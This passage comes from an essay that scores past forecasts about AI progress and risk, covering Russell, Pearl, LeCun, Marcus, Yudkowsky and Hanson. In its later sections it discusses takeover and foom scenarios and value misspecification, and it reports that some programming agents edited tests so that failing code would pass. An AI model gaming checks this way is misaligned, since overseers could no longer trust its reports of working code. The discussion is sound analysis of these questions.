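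Such a forecast can be tested only if it names the missing idea, or at least something machines will be unable to do without it. Claude Shannon came close to doing this in 1963, when he wrote that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, and that this might take "significant innovation". More recent forecasters have been more specific.

### Russell's four missing abilities

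Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, listed the breakthroughs he thought were still to come in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He did not expect faster computers to be enough, because running a bad method on a faster machine only gives the wrong answer sooner. The table compares his list with the systems of late 2026.

| Missing ability | The difficulty, according to Russell | Late 2026 |
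|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | A machine needs knowledge in order to read, and has to read to get knowledge | Achieved for most practical purposes |
| Cumulative learning of concepts and theories | Scientists build on earlier ideas, while deep learning starts from raw data | Partly achieved |
| Discovering actions | People plan in large units, such as "go to the airport", which programmers had to supply to machines | Partly achieved in software, much less in robots |
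| Managing mental activity | A thinker has to choose which lines of thought are worth pursuing | Largely achieved in mathematics and programming |

The first ability did not need a breakthrough after 2019. Researchers had published the transformer two years earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-2 the year the book came out. The circular dependence between reading and knowledge turned out not to be a serious obstacle, because a network that predicts text can improve a little at both with each batch of examples.

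The other three are harder to judge. AI systems build on existing mathematics when they prove new theorems, which is a kind of cumulative learning. But a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't retain what it worked out for one user unless someone saves notes or trains it again. Russell considered the discovery of actions the most important step, and he wanted a machine that could find them through experience. Models now divide a day's programming into sensible parts, but they learned many of those parts from people's descriptions of their own work.

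His list therefore identified the abilities that mattered well, but it was less reliable about which of them required new ideas. He suggested about eighty years for human-level AI, called this more conservative than most researchers' estimates, and warned that breakthroughs are hard to predict. His example was Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

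### Pearl's ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a more exact account of what was missing. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he called the ladder of causation:

1. *Association.* What does seeing one thing tell us about another? A low barometer reading makes a storm more likely.
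2. *Intervention.* What happens if we do something? Pushing the barometer's needle down does not bring a storm. Pearl writes the first probability as P(storm | low needle) and the second as P(storm | do(low needle)).
3. *Counterfactuals.* What would have happened if things had been different? Would the roof have survived if the storm had missed the town?

Data from one level generally cannot answer questions on a higher level without assumptions about what causes what. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. The trial produces the same numbers in both cases. But if a patient took the drug and did not recover, the probability that this patient would have recovered without it is 0 in the first case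 and 1 in the second.

Pearl described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting and concluded that systems that learn only from data were stuck on the first level. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion assumed that such systems learn from passive observations, like a table of barometer readings and storms. Language models learn from text, which is full of instructions, reports of experiments, and remarks such as "if you had braked, you would have missed the dog". In a 2023 interview with the magazine of the American Statistical Association, Pearl accepted that language models get round the limit this way, because the people who wrote the text already had causal models of the world.

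*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) shows how quickly language models changed. It reused questions that psychologists had put to people in 2004 about objects such as mops, pencils and whistles. The psychologists' theory was that the meaning of a word like "mop" depends on a network of causes linking the object's form, use and history. GPT-4's answers showed signs of this causal structure, but GPT-3's did not.

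Models that use tools can also intervene for themselves. A programming agent does an experiment when it changes one line, runs the program again and compares the results. Neither machines nor people can work out causes from passive data alone, as Pearl's theorem shows. But his claim was wrong as a forecast that learning machines would be unable to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

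### The object on the pushed table

In early 2022 LeCun argued that a language model could never learn, for example, that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He said that no text explains this because it is too obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly the following year. Current models can also identify cases where the object would not simply move with the table, such as when it is a ball or someone jerks the table.

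LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the sentence down. But, as with Bar-Hillel's toy box, a network can learn from text about related things, such as trays, spilled drinks and crockery in removal vans. Two researchers writing in The Conversation made a similar mistake when they argued that GPT-3 could not work out unusual uses of objects, such as fanning a flame with a paper map or rolling out wrinkles with a thermos, because it had no arms or hands. GPT-4, which had no arms or hands either, answered their three questions correctly when they tested it. They pointed out that it had been trained on images as well as text, so it is unclear whether text alone would have been enough.

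The example came from an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, in which LeCun also named three main challenges for machine learning:

- *Learning to represent the world.* LeCun proposed self-supervised learning, in which a machine predicts missing parts of its input without human labels. This was an excellent forecast of the method, which is how language models first learn. But he expected the important results to come from video.
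- *Learning to reason in a way that suits gradient-based training*, the kind of gradual adjustment that backpropagation makes possible. Language models now do this by writing out their reasoning, although LeCun had in mind a search through a machine's internal model of the world.
- *Learning plans at several levels of detail.* LeCun said he had no idea how to solve this. It is close to what Russell called discovering actions, and the verdict is the same.

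In the same interview, LeCun listed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) among the topics that were not fundamental. He expected it to become obsolete, useless or easy once machines had learned good representations. Reinforcement learning instead became one of the main sources of progress in reasoning. On a generous reading, he was right that it would become easy, since it worked well on networks that had already learned to predict text.

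LeCun's broader claim, made in a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, was that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe. He later supported this with a calculation, reported in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte a second, which comes to nearly 60 million megabytes. LeCun rounds this up to 10¹⁴ bytes and compares it with a language model's training text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

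The calculation shows that children take in a great deal of visual data, but not that they need it to become intelligent. Much of what the eye receives each second repeats the second before. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data and are no less intelligent. They do learn from touch, sound and movement, so LeCun could still be right that some contact with the physical world is necessary, but the calculation does not establish this.

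### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be supplemented with other methods. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* listed ten limits of deep learning, including that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to handle nested structure and could not inherently tell causes from correlations. He wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic methods, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

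Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" disputed the idea that scaling would be enough. Researchers at OpenAI had found that language models' predictions improved in a regular way as the models grew. Marcus replied that the observed pattern might not hold forever, and that predicting words is not the same as comprehension.

Within a few months Marcus was also in a dispute about whether larger models had solved his earlier examples. In January 2020 he had published a set of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. One asked how many trophies there would be if two were on a table and another was added, and GPT-2 answered five. Scott Alexander ran the questions again on a later version of GPT-3 for Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, and described a repeating pattern in which critics find a task that a model fails, a larger model succeeds, and the critics choose a slightly harder task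 as the one that needs true intelligence. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that later models had fixed some examples but not the general problems, including physical, social and practical reasoning.

Both had a point. A newer model's correct answer to a published example proves little, because developers may have trained on it. But no number of correct answers can refute the claim that models have not solved "physical reasoning" unless its author says what error rate would count as success.

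Marcus has graded the 2022 essay more than once. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, from 2024, he marked almost every statement as still true or still open. Some of those marks were fair. Deep learning had not replaced radiologists, despite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that it would, and there is still no household robot that safely does whatever people ask. Other marks were unfair, such as the one for his statement that self-driving cars had no commercial rollout, since Waymo had been charging passengers for driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020. His statement that machines were a long way from "genuinely" understanding language is too vague to score. His view that deep learning is best where "rough-ready results" are enough looks wrong now that AI systems produce long proofs in which every step has to be correct.

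A year later, Marcus claimed more in *Five ways in which the last 3 months … have vindicated "Deep learning is hitting a wall"*. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 had improved by reasoning at length before answering, which he took as proof that language models had needed new techniques. He also counted R1 as partly neurosymbolic because its training used a "rule-based reward system" to check some answers. He admitted he had not foreseen how well Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web sources, would work.

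The argument about R1 is weak because a rule that compares a network's answer with the correct one is not a symbolic part of the network. Rosenblatt's perceptron learned from such a comparison in the 1950s, and researchers don't call it neurosymbolic. Marcus has a better case when a model runs a program or uses a proof checker, because a symbolic system then performs part of the task.

### New insights or ordinary engineering

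The disagreement about R1 is part of a larger difficulty in scoring all these forecasts. Developers did not only make language models bigger after 2022. They made wide use of three additions:

- *Human feedback.* People compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.
- *Reinforcement learning on reasoning.* A model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.
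- *Tools.* The model can search the web, run code and read the results.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that this extra training means chatbots are "not simply language models". Sceptics can therefore say that scaling alone was not enough and that researchers found the missing ideas, while their opponents can say that engineers removed obstacles one at a time, as they do with any technology.

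The history of the ideas mostly supports the engineers' view. Researchers published a method for learning from human preferences in 2017. By the time Marcus's essay appeared in March 2022, researchers had applied it to language models, prompted models to write out their reasoning and built a model that searched the web. Reinforcement learning is decades older. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun himself says that people have known since the 1960s how to generate possible steps and pick the best, though he adds that the training methods are key.

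At least one person, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also anticipated the next step. He wrote in June 2024 that letting models think for the equivalent of months would produce "an insane jump in capability", and OpenAI released o1 that September. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he had inferred this from research on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human go players, which showed that extra computing during play could substitute for extra training. Since he could infer the advance from published research on a board game, it does not seem to have required a breakthrough on the scale of 1.7 Einsteins.

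But this is also evidence against the slogan that scale is all you need. Aschenbrenner (2024) attributed the progress up to GPT-4 to "consistent trends in scaling up deep learning", but his forecast of long reasoning involved using a model differently as well as making it larger. An old idea can also become a breakthrough when somebody makes it work, as backpropagation did in 1986.

The additions could have settled the argument only if each side had committed itself in advance. Marcus could have named a task, such as long mathematical proofs, and predicted that no system would do it until designers built in explicit operations on symbols. He would also have had to say whether a program that grades answers counted as such an operation. LeCun could have defined a "pure" language model in 2022. He now says that systems which generate many answers and use a second network to choose among them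 are "no longer pure LLMs". The distinction is reasonable, but he drew it after those systems had succeeded. Believers in scaling could have fixed a training method, predicted what it would do at a hundred times the size, and accepted that they were wrong if developers had to change the method.

In 2025 Marcus drew attention to an experiment by Apple researchers in which leading models failed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with many discs. With ten discs the solution takes 1,023 moves, and the models had to write out every one. A model that can run code needs only a short program to print them all. Whether this solves the puzzle or avoids it depends on whether the program counts as part of the system.

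Nobody has tested the claim that size alone would have been enough, because developers changed their methods as they enlarged their models. There is more evidence against the claim that progress needed unknown principles. Since 2022, models have gone from making mistakes in school arithmetic to proving new theorems, using ideas that researchers already had. This does not show that the same ideas will be enough for everything else.

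### Forecasts that are still open

LeCun left Meta and now runs AMI Labs, a company that has raised over $1 billion to try a different approach. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". In his conversation with Manyika, he gives three reasons why language models will not get there:

1. They try to predict every detail of their input. This works for text, where a model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 words. It fails for video, because nobody can list all the possible next frames.
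2. They lack a world model, which LeCun defines as something that takes the state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with such a model could search for actions that lead to its goal, even in situations it has never met.
3. Their developers train them on common questions, but there is always a long tail of unusual ones on which they may suddenly fail.

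His alternative, called JEPA, leaves unpredictable details out of its predictions. When a camera turns to show more of a room, for example, nobody can predict the exact pattern of the floor tiles, but it is easy to predict that there will be a floor. One part of the system converts each piece of video into a list of numbers, and another predicts the later list from the earlier one. Training encourages the lists to keep whatever is predictable and drop the rest. The main danger is that the system learns to produce the same list for every video. Its predictions would then be perfect but useless, so designers have to prevent this.

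Some evidence supports his view. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes models that learned to predict sequences from small artificial worlds. They recovered the hidden layout of the simplest worlds but did worse as the number of possible states grew. In the board game Othello, they predicted legal moves accurately but were bad at inferring where the pieces were. Mitchell also cites Apple experiments in which models did much worse on simple sums after researchers added an irrelevant detail, such as five of the kiwis being smaller than average.

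LeCun goes too far when he applies the argument to all action. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). But agents that finish a day's programming must often predict what a change to the code will do. His criticism is much stronger for robots. He asks why no machine can learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt, as a ten-year-old can (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*).

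Marcus now agrees with much of this. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (late 2025), he called for neurosymbolic AI, world models and causality, and repeated that language models would never be reliable enough, however much data they had. He does not think human-level AI is impossible. In December 2024 he also bet money on a forecast with a deadline, against Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet covers ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

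| Forecast | When people can judge it |
|---|---|
| AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks (Marcus, 2024) | End of 2027 |
| Language models will be largely obsolete, except for narrow uses (LeCun, about 2025) | About 2030 |
| AI will at best be on a good path to human intelligence, but not there yet (LeCun, 2026) | April 2031 |
| Language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence (both) | No date |

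Marcus could lose his bet and still be right about scaling, because the terms concern what AI systems can do, not how they do it. The same is true of LeCun's household tests. If a robot learns to clear a table on its first attempt, people will still need to know whether its designers built it around a language model, a world model like JEPA, or both.

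## Early forecasts by theorists of AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, also thought that progress depended on new ideas, but around 2000 he expected to find them himself within about ten years. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later became the people most responsible for the theory that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Critics of that theory often cite Yudkowsky's early forecasts, a few of which failed badly.

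### A race against nanotechnology

In 1996, while still a teenager, Yudkowsky calculated that a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, would occur in 2021. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes this among forecasts based on hardware, but the forecast also relied on a theory of how AI would speed up hardware progress. Computing speed was doubling about every two years. Yudkowsky reasoned that once AIs as quick as people did the research, the next doubling would take two years. The AIs would then think twice as fast, so the doubling after that would take one year, the next six months, and so on, for a total of four years. The sum is correct, but it assumes that only thinking time limits progress. Chip factories also take years to build, and cleverer designers can shorten construction only to a limited extent.

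By 1999 Yudkowsky was more worried about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He thought someone would almost certainly misuse it, and that human extinction was the likely result. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that it would arrive "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky's evidence was that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and position single atoms. With a time machine, he wrote, 100K of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight. That may be true, but it doesn't show how long researchers would need to find the information themselves. He also recalled a graph of shrinking components that reached atomic size around 2035, but set it aside because recent advances seemed to have overtaken it.

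Yudkowsky's answer to the danger was to build a superhuman AI first. He helped to found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for this purpose in 2000. *The Plan to Singularity*, an online document he last revised in 2001, sets a target date of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable". He presented this as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies and explicitly denied that it was the most likely date. The date for AI was therefore based partly on the mistaken date for nanotechnology.

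The same year, the institute forecast that its "final-stage AI" would reach a superhuman level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that he had widened his real guess, 2008 to 2015, until a date outside the range seemed unlikely. No such machine existed by the end of 2020. The forecast was about the institute's own AI, which it never built, so it was wrong about more than the date.

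### Designing a mind from theory

The plan was to write a "seed AI", a program that understands its own code well enough to improve it. In 2001 the institute was developing a programming language for this, called Flare, whose documentation promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. Yudkowsky's long paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* divided a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each level was made from the one below. Thoughts, for example, combined concepts roughly as sentences combine words.

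By about 2005 he was planning to use a deeper successor to this theory. He told would-be programmers that a project with a deeper theory needed fewer people. With a good enough theory, he said, the team could be very small, although its members "will have to be brilliant".

The linking assumption behind the forecast was that a mind has parts a theorist can identify, and that once the theory is right, a few people can write those parts down as code. Newell and Simon had made a similar assumption, but they had working programs. Garfinkel, who admits that he had not properly read the technical papers, knows of no promising later work that builds on them. The systems that succeeded were not built according to this plan. Nobody designed a level of concepts or a level of thoughts for a language model, and researchers have to study a trained model to find out what is inside it.

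### A brain in a box in a basement

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They debated live in June 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges with some later essays. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a jump, within weeks or even hours, to an AI far more intelligent than anything else in the world.

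At the live debate he used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", for the path he imagined. A small team would combine some deep insights of its own with published research, work in its basement for a while and produce a program smart enough to reprogram itself.

The jump depends on feedback. Suppose each improvement the program makes to itself enables it to find *k* more of the same size. If *k* is 0.5, a single improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never passes 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky compared this feedback to a nuclear chain reaction. Hanson also expected an economy with intelligent machines to grow very fast, but he thought improvements would come from many firms trading with one another. He didn't think a single program could improve fast enough to get far ahead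 of the rest.

Garfinkel picks out four reasons that Yudkowsky gave for expecting so much from a small project:

- The human genome fits into less than a gigabyte.
- The brain does not look very complicated next to human technology such as an operating system.
- Chimpanzees have brains much like ours and do no science at all, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind.

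These are reasons to think that a short program could be intelligent, and they have held up well in one respect, since the code that defines and trains a language model is short. But that code does nothing useful until it has run for weeks on thousands of chips and processed a large part of what people have written. Similarly, a genome is the plan for a learner who then needs twenty years of experience. Garfinkel points out that even if ten million lines of code were enough for a human-level system, computing power could still be the main obstacle.

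Hanson argued from the history of technology that inventions usually begin in many incompatible versions, as cars did when some ran on steam, and converge on one as people learn what works. He expected AI designs to converge too, which would make parts easy to share. He also thought that large insights were rare and that most useful tools depend on thousands of small ones from a large community.

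### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) lists the book's claims that events have since tested and compares how surprised Yudkowsky's and Hanson's readers would have been by each outcome. The table follows that list, with verdicts as of late 2026.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, with its hand-written facts, a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
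| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a narrow margin | Yudkowsky was right |
| Does human-level AI need great computing power? | No, a 2008 desktop would probably do | Yes, along with a vast store of knowledge | Hanson was right about how developers did it |
| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson was right |
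| Do improvements in one project help the others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson was right |
| Does AI need what people already know? | Much less than Hanson thought | Yes, a great deal | Mostly Hanson |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Many, mostly small | Too vague to score |

Hanson did better on the questions that mattered most to the debate, but he also made serious mistakes. He praised Cyc for its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration", and conceded only in 2011 that it might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong form. Yudkowsky had called nearly all of Cyc bogus, on the grounds that storing the word "apple" in a tree of other words does not give a program any knowledge of apples. Hanson's preferred route to machine intelligence, scanning brains and running the scans, has made little progress compared with machine learning.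 Scott Alexander says in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that this makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. One reader of the 2023 comparison objected that it credits Hanson with predictions he would not have recognised as his own.

On whether AIs could share what they learn, Yudkowsky gave the example of two AIs of the same design that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple, and their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language". This is a fair description of networks trained separately from scratch, since averaging the parameters of two such networks usually produces nonsense. But averaging two networks that started as copies of the same one often produces a working network. Developers can also copy a whole network or train one on another's answers. Nearly all of them use transformers, so an improvement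 in one company's language model often works in another's, and in programs for speech and images.

For a while, human knowledge seemed less necessary for AI. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than the programs that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, who replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. But DeepMind's best program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, began by imitating people. Language models then learned mostly from human writing. Their later training on problems with checkable answers is closer to AlphaGo Zero's, but it starts from a network already trained on that writing.

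Yudkowsky has since claimed another success, recalling that he argued against Hanson that one simple design would handle many subjects, since people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". The 2023 comparison includes a search of the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex", which did not find this argument. Yudkowsky did say in the book that a machine as good as people at biological research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs. That claim is about breadth rather than simple design, and it looks sensible given the breadth of language models.

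Yudkowsky's largest error was about computing power. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as clever as a human one could probably run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky has replied that researchers needed that much because of their own limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since no one has shown that a 2008 desktop couldn't run such a program. But his reply is about what ideal programmers could do, so it doesn't defend his forecast of what researchers would do.

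Yudkowsky's prediction of "foom", a sudden jump in capability once an AI can redesign itself better than its makers can, remains unsettled. AI systems now write much of the code behind their successors, and so far several companies' systems have improved in parallel over years. This is evidence against the jump coming from a single team in a basement, but it could still happen later at a company with a great many chips.

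### Garfinkel's chosen examples

Garfinkel's list of six complaints begins with the nanotechnology forecast, the 2001 forecast and the Hanson debate. The next two concern arguments that he thinks Yudkowsky treated as stronger than they were, and the last is that Yudkowsky never publicly took account of his mixed record. Garfinkel was criticising the habit of deferring to Yudkowsky, who by 2022 considered an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI nearly certain. Garfinkel also took the risk seriously. That year he put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at a few per cent, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes him as a supporter of more work on AI safety.

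Garfinkel headed his list of Yudkowsky's failed predictions "some cherry-picked examples" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. It would include a bet about the Mathematical Olympiad that Yudkowsky won. Readers can't calculate a success rate from such a list. Garfinkel later explained that he had meant to cover the belief that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. If so, he chose the examples for their importance as well as their failure, which makes them more informative than a random set of bad guesses, although he already knew the outcomes when he chose them.

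Garfinkel overstates Yudkowsky's view at one point, writing that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the answer Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky said this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after the AI has nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before the critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology, which is still an extraordinary forecast.

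Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999 and has disowned the work. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. This is a good reason not to attribute the old views to him now, but the forecast is still part of his record. It matters more whether he learned from it. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky's essays about his early mistakes focus on his failure to see that AI itself would be dangerous, not on his overconfidence about dates. Garfinkel seems to have missed a 2021 dialogue in which Yudkowsky brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected nanotechnological war before 2015, and blames the standards of 1999, when few people put probabilities on such things.

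Yudkowsky's youth explains less about his other forecasts. He was in his mid-twenties when he was recruiting a tiny team to build a seed AI, and 31 when he described the basement scenario.

The researcher Richard Ngo made a better defence of Yudkowsky, who was among the first to see that the behaviour of very capable AI would be a serious problem. Ngo called a mixed track record "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. People who never make bold claims have no failures for critics to cite. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone's. Garfinkel answered that being original and giving accurate probabilities are separate skills. The two men agree on more than their tone suggests. Early insight is a reason to read someone's arguments carefully, but only a weak reason to accept their figure of 99 per cent.

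Yudkowsky has also accused his more cautious critics of forecasting worse than he did. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that around 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was guided by a median estimate of thirty years to human-level AI and a risk of ruin below 10 per cent. A researcher it had funded agreed that this was roughly its view and that thirty years now looked too long. But he denied that the view had much effect on grants for technical research, because people who think AI might come soon usually plan for that case anyway. The thirty years have not passed, and the estimate of ruin cannot be checked yet. Yudkowsky's complaint is partly reasonable, since the funder's caution did not make its dates accurate, but his own predicted date of 2008 was no better.

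### Tiny smiling faces

The longest-running dispute about the early theory concerns human values. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using the result as the basic motive of a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this objection was contradictory because it assumed that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could not tell a smiley face from a person.

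Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that any set of examples fits more than one category. If the training photographs show smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, the categories "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" sort them identically, but only the second includes a molecular smiley face, which the machine has never seen. The photographs alone don't determine which category the machine learns, because that also depends on how it generalises. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two categories.

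The count is correct, but like the no-free-lunch theorem, it covers every possible category and doesn't show which ones a real network learns. Yudkowsky concluded from it that the real problem "is one of communication", meaning that people would have to transmit the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data could fully settle. He thought a solution had to go beyond learning from human-labelled examples.

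Yet the same essay supposes that Hibbard succeeds, and that the AI's idea of a smile matches his exactly. The AI behaves well while it is weak, but once it is powerful, it "would rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. This AI has the wrong goal, even though it understands smiles correctly.

A year earlier, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky had imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its user specifies come true. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user asks it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

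### Understanding, specifying and caring

After language models became good at following instructions, many people took stories like Yudkowsky's about the Outcome Pump as failed predictions. A model asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, as in that story, will suggest calling the fire brigade. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the story, protesting that it was never about what an AI could understand.

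He is right about that text, because the pump has no mind and so cannot misunderstand anyone. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the underlying thesis for an AI that can learn nothing more from people once its makers finish it. Such an AI would need a large amount of information about what people want. Language models contain a large amount of information that they got from people, so they are consistent with the thesis.

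Matthew Barnett made a more careful criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which readers often confuse with the popular one. He stated that MIRI's researchers never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. He claimed they saw two separate difficulties: specifying human values in a form that a machine could use and people could inspect, and making the machine pursue those values. Barnett argued that the first had turned out much easier than MIRI expected, because GPT-4 could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and report its judgements in plain English.

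Several older texts support him, including "Communication" in *Magical Categories*. In 2016 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote that safely extracting a person's preferences from a model of that person "would be no easy task". The following year Soares showed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI. Soares said the instruction caused trouble because it left out other things Mickey cared about.

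Other passages support Yudkowsky. MIRI's technical agenda states that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still be made to pursue them. The agenda compares a system that understands these goals but doesn't pursue them to people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

In the discussion under Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He wrote that the hard part was always getting something into an AI's preferences, and that getting it into the AI's predictions was easy. But he was responding more to the popular criticism than to Barnett's. Rob Bensinger, a colleague, conceded that neither of them had expected AI to have such good language skills so early, and asked how those skills would help to control a superintelligence.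 Another participant pointed out that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a short specification of human values, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger knows nothing about the decision and cannot keep up with a fast machine, whereas a language model's knowledge of values is already inside the system that acts.

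The early texts forecast that human values would be hard to specify, not that machines would fail to understand people. For everyday purposes, that forecast was wrong. Developers write ordinary sentences about how a model should behave and train it on examples and ratings, and the model usually applies those instructions sensibly to cases that nobody listed. Yudkowsky was also thinking of cases that nobody has yet imagined, involving far more powerful machines, and the forecast remains untested for those.

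Barnett later restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that people around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, but that language models mostly do what the user meant. This argument is stronger than his earlier one, because an AI can predict what people want without doing it. But there are exceptions of the kind the theory describes. Programming agents whose training rewarded passing tests have sometimes learned to make a failing test pass by changing the test instead of repairing the program, although the same models can explain that no user would want this.

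### The path and the destination

Most of Yudkowsky's clear failures were about how AI would develop: the date, the size of the team, the hardware and the secrecy of its progress. His forecasts about what a superhuman AI would do to people are still unsettled, because nobody has built one that is free to act as he describes. Evidence from weaker systems is mixed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) reports that theorists' worry that training a network only to predict text might produce an agent with its own goals has mostly not come true. Developers have had more trouble with models that adopt a harmful character.

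The two kinds of error are related. In the scenario of an AI built in a basement, people get only one attempt, because the program goes from harmless to unstoppable before anyone can correct it. If AI instead improves over years at several companies, developers can find some faults while the systems are still weak. The danger then comes from faults that appear only later or that competition discourages developers from fixing. The basement scenario also assumed that programmers would write the AI's goal by hand, which led to the worry that the AI would follow the goal literally rather than as intended.

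Yudkowsky's mistake about how AI would develop makes the future look more dangerous in some ways and safer in others. He had expected a machine whose designers understood its parts because they had written them. He now regards the success of deep learning as very bad news, because nobody can identify a system's goals by inspecting its billions of parameters. He considers the central role of language models a small piece of good news, because some of their reasoning is in sentences that people can read.

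## How theories that succeeded and forecasts from trends compare

To judge whether theory is a worse guide to AI than other methods, one needs to know how often theories succeeded as well as how often they failed, and how accurate forecasts from trends or general judgement were. Theorists disagreed about computing power, for example. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a desktop computer would probably be powerful enough for AI, but a few others had already argued that AI lacked hardware more than anything else.

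### Early arguments for scale

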